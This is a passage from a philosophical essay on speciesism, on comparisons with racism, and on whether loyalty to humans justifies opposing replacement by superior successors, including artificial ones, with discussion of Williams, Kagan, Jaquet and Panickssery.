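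Julian Savulescu, who also replied to Williams, denies that impartiality requires the universe to have a point of view. People can value consciousness and rationality, and think suffering is bad, without supposing that it has one. Grau says that Williams would have no real objection to someone who simply valued these things and didn't value humanity, but would point out that such values have no firmer foundation than his own. That seems fair, but it leaves the dispute undecided, because Williams has shown only that a person may be loyal to humans, and not that a utilitarian is wrong to be impartial.

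Singer and Savulescu also object that Williams's tormented observer notices only suffering. An observer who also took in the world's happiness might be glad that the world exists. Grau answers that nobody who felt all that suffering would be much consoled by the happiness. He compares this to Alyosha's refusal, in *The Brothers Karamazov*, to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But a doctor who would collapse if she felt every patient's pain can still decide whom to treat first. So even if nobody could bear to be the observer, it doesn't follow that we shouldn't count everyone's interests.

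Savulescu's main complaint is that species is an arbitrary category that depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the people we know have a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Savulescu has the wrong concept in mind. People had an idea of a human being long before they knew about genes, and the silicon people would count as human under it.

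This is a good reply, but it makes Williams's defence less useful against replacement. If silicon neighbours can be human in the ordinary sense, then perhaps artificial descendants who grow up among us and live as we do can be too. Loyalty to humans would then give us no reason to prevent them from gradually taking our place, though it would still give us a reason to oppose successors who lived very differently.

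Savulescu also points out that doctors disconnect feeding tubes from people with severe brain damage, and he takes this to show that we value capacities and not humanity. Grau thinks other practices count against this, and borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can't think or feel. Diamond argues that we learn what a human being is partly through such practices, so we don't derive our concern for humans from a list of their abilities. McMahan accepts that these practices are difficult to justify if only an individual's capacities matter, but he asks whether this is a problem for the theory or for the practices.

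A preference utilitarian can explain this more easily by saying that people don't want anyone to eat them or their relatives. Diamond could answer that people have this preference because of what a human being already means to them. Even if she is right, the preference utilitarian can count the preference.

Savulescu says that self-interest might make it rational to resist the aliens even if morality required us to give up our lives. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance on moral grounds. Savulescu suggests elsewhere in the essay that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

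Grau claims that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to say how much. He accepts that a non-human could sometimes have a higher moral status than a human, so his position doesn't rule out replacing humanity.

### The comparison with racism

Whether favouring humans is like racism depends on what makes racism wrong. Racism might be wrong because racists hold false beliefs, disregard other people's interests, or divide people up arbitrarily.

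Kagan objects to Singer that favouring humans need not be a prejudice. According to *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Kagan thinks a belief is a prejudice if someone holds it on evidence they would reject as inadequate elsewhere. Racists do this when they make false claims about intelligence or character. But someone may find it intuitively obvious that human interests count for more. If they also trust their moral intuitions on other questions, they are applying their usual standards, and Kagan says this isn't prejudice.

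This defence doesn't cover everyone. A person who is sure that machines can't feel, and has never looked at the evidence because the belief is convenient, is prejudiced by Kagan's own test. Racism also doesn't always depend on false beliefs. Jaquet describes Buck, a white man who has never thought about anyone's moral worth but is clearly a racist, because he treats black people worse out of disrespect. Savulescu points out that racists could drop their rationalisations and simply favour their own race.

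The paper on peer disagreement defends Kagan's conclusion in another way, without claiming that speciesism is true. It treats a belief as prejudiced if the believer is irrational, ignores relevant evidence and has bad motives. It lists more than twenty philosophers whose views it counts as speciesist and argues that at least some are as able, well informed and sincere as their opponents. An opponent who recognises this can't consistently call them prejudiced. This is a good reason to be polite to them, but able and sincere people can still share a bias they haven't noticed.

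On Singer's own account, racists give equal interests unequal weight. The belief that humans matter more from an impartial standpoint also involves this, but fear of death doesn't. Partiality is harder to judge. A white landlord who says he merely likes having white tenants is still ignoring the interests of the people he turns away. But someone who would prefer humanity not to build its successors isn't turning away anyone who exists. This difference is decisive on the prior-existence view but not on the total view.

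The remaining explanation is that race is an arbitrary basis for treating people differently. Barnett makes the same complaint about species, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound reasonable. But a parent's love is arbitrary in the same way, since nothing about my child makes her pain worse than another child's. Barnett also writes in his short posts that morality is arbitrary, and that he chooses to give substantial value to people alive now. If he can choose to favour them, he needs another reason why others can't choose to favour humanity.

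### Why being a person isn't enough

People who favour humans often try to avoid the comparison with racism by saying that humans matter more because they are persons, meaning self-aware beings who can reason. This gives them a reason to save a man before a pig, but not to favour humans over successors who are also persons.

Kagan notes that nobody watching Superman in pain thinks his pain matters less because he isn't human, and concludes that most of us aren't really speciesists. He suggests that we instead favour "modal persons", those who are persons or could have been. The table compares several explanations of why some beings' interests might deserve more weight.

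| What earns extra weight | Typical human over a pig | Human who can't reason over a pig | Human over a successor who is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being a person | Yes | No | No |
| Being a modal person | Yes | Only if they could have been a person | No |
| Having greater mental abilities | Yes | Only if theirs are greater | No, and the successor may count for more |

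If all persons count equally, each successor counts as much as each of us, and a larger number of successors can outweigh us. If moral status rises with ability, even a single successor may count for more than one of us. Savulescu, who is sympathetic to the idea that moral status comes in degrees, accepts that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live".

Jaquet doubts that most people care about personhood as much as Kagan thinks. He also argues that a good definition of speciesism has to match a good definition of racism. His character Barb mistreats black people but has nothing against Asians and Latinos. She is still a racist, so we could still be speciesists even if we treated Superman as an equal.

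He also cites an experiment in which Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people to imagine the Atlans, aliens with minds like ours. If they could save either a human or an Atlan but not both, only a third of participants said they would toss a coin, and more than half said they would save the human. When the alternative was a newly discovered ape with similar mental abilities, 85 per cent said they would save the human. These results count against Kagan's claim that we treat all persons alike. But they don't show that participants thought humans matter more from an impartial point of view, since a mother who saves her child from a fire instead of someone else's needn't think that the other child matters less.

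Jaquet then imagines glasses that show a bright aura around nearly every person and almost nothing else. If people cared only about personhood, they would start treating humans without an aura as badly as they treat animals. He expects they wouldn't, and infers that people cite reason and self-awareness mainly to justify a preference they already have. This is only a prediction, but a plausible one. If he is right, people who say humanity should survive because humans can reason are probably mistaken about their own motives. Their argument would also favour successors who reason better.

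### Preferring one's own kind

AI researcher Nina Panickssery avoids this difficulty by not claiming that humans deserve more weight. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She thinks supporters of replacement are asking her to ignore this preference.

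Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, as in our evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept a fast computer simulation of human evolution if it was accurate and everyone in it lived a full life.

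One commenter objected that having an innate preference isn't the same as endorsing it, since he also has an innate urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another replied that acting on that urge would undermine our other aims, whereas we can keep a preference for humans without giving up much else. The first answered that a preference for humans might well conflict with his wish to spread joy in all its forms. On the total view, it does conflict whenever humans use resources that would make more successors happy. But this shows only that acting on the preference means giving up some of something else we value, which is true of most preferences.

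He also suggested that we might come to love successors as we love our grandchildren. That could happen, but someone who doesn't love them yet has no duty to treat the wish as already changed. Another commenter worried that most people might come to favour enhanced children and regard having an ordinary child as a form of abuse. Only a minority would then share Panickssery's preference, so preference utilitarianism would give it correspondingly little weight.

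Her comparison with family is most convincing when the successors kill or sterilise people. It is less clear when people willingly have artificial children, because it is hard to say whether such children would be more like the chimps' descendants or the llamas. People would have made them, perhaps from human ideas and values, but they wouldn't be biological descendants. Someone else as attached to family as she is might count them as family.

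Panickssery says it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to theirs. The successors could say the same about their own kind. A preference utilitarian would have to count both her preference and theirs, and might find that theirs outweighed hers, but would have no grounds for calling hers a mistake.
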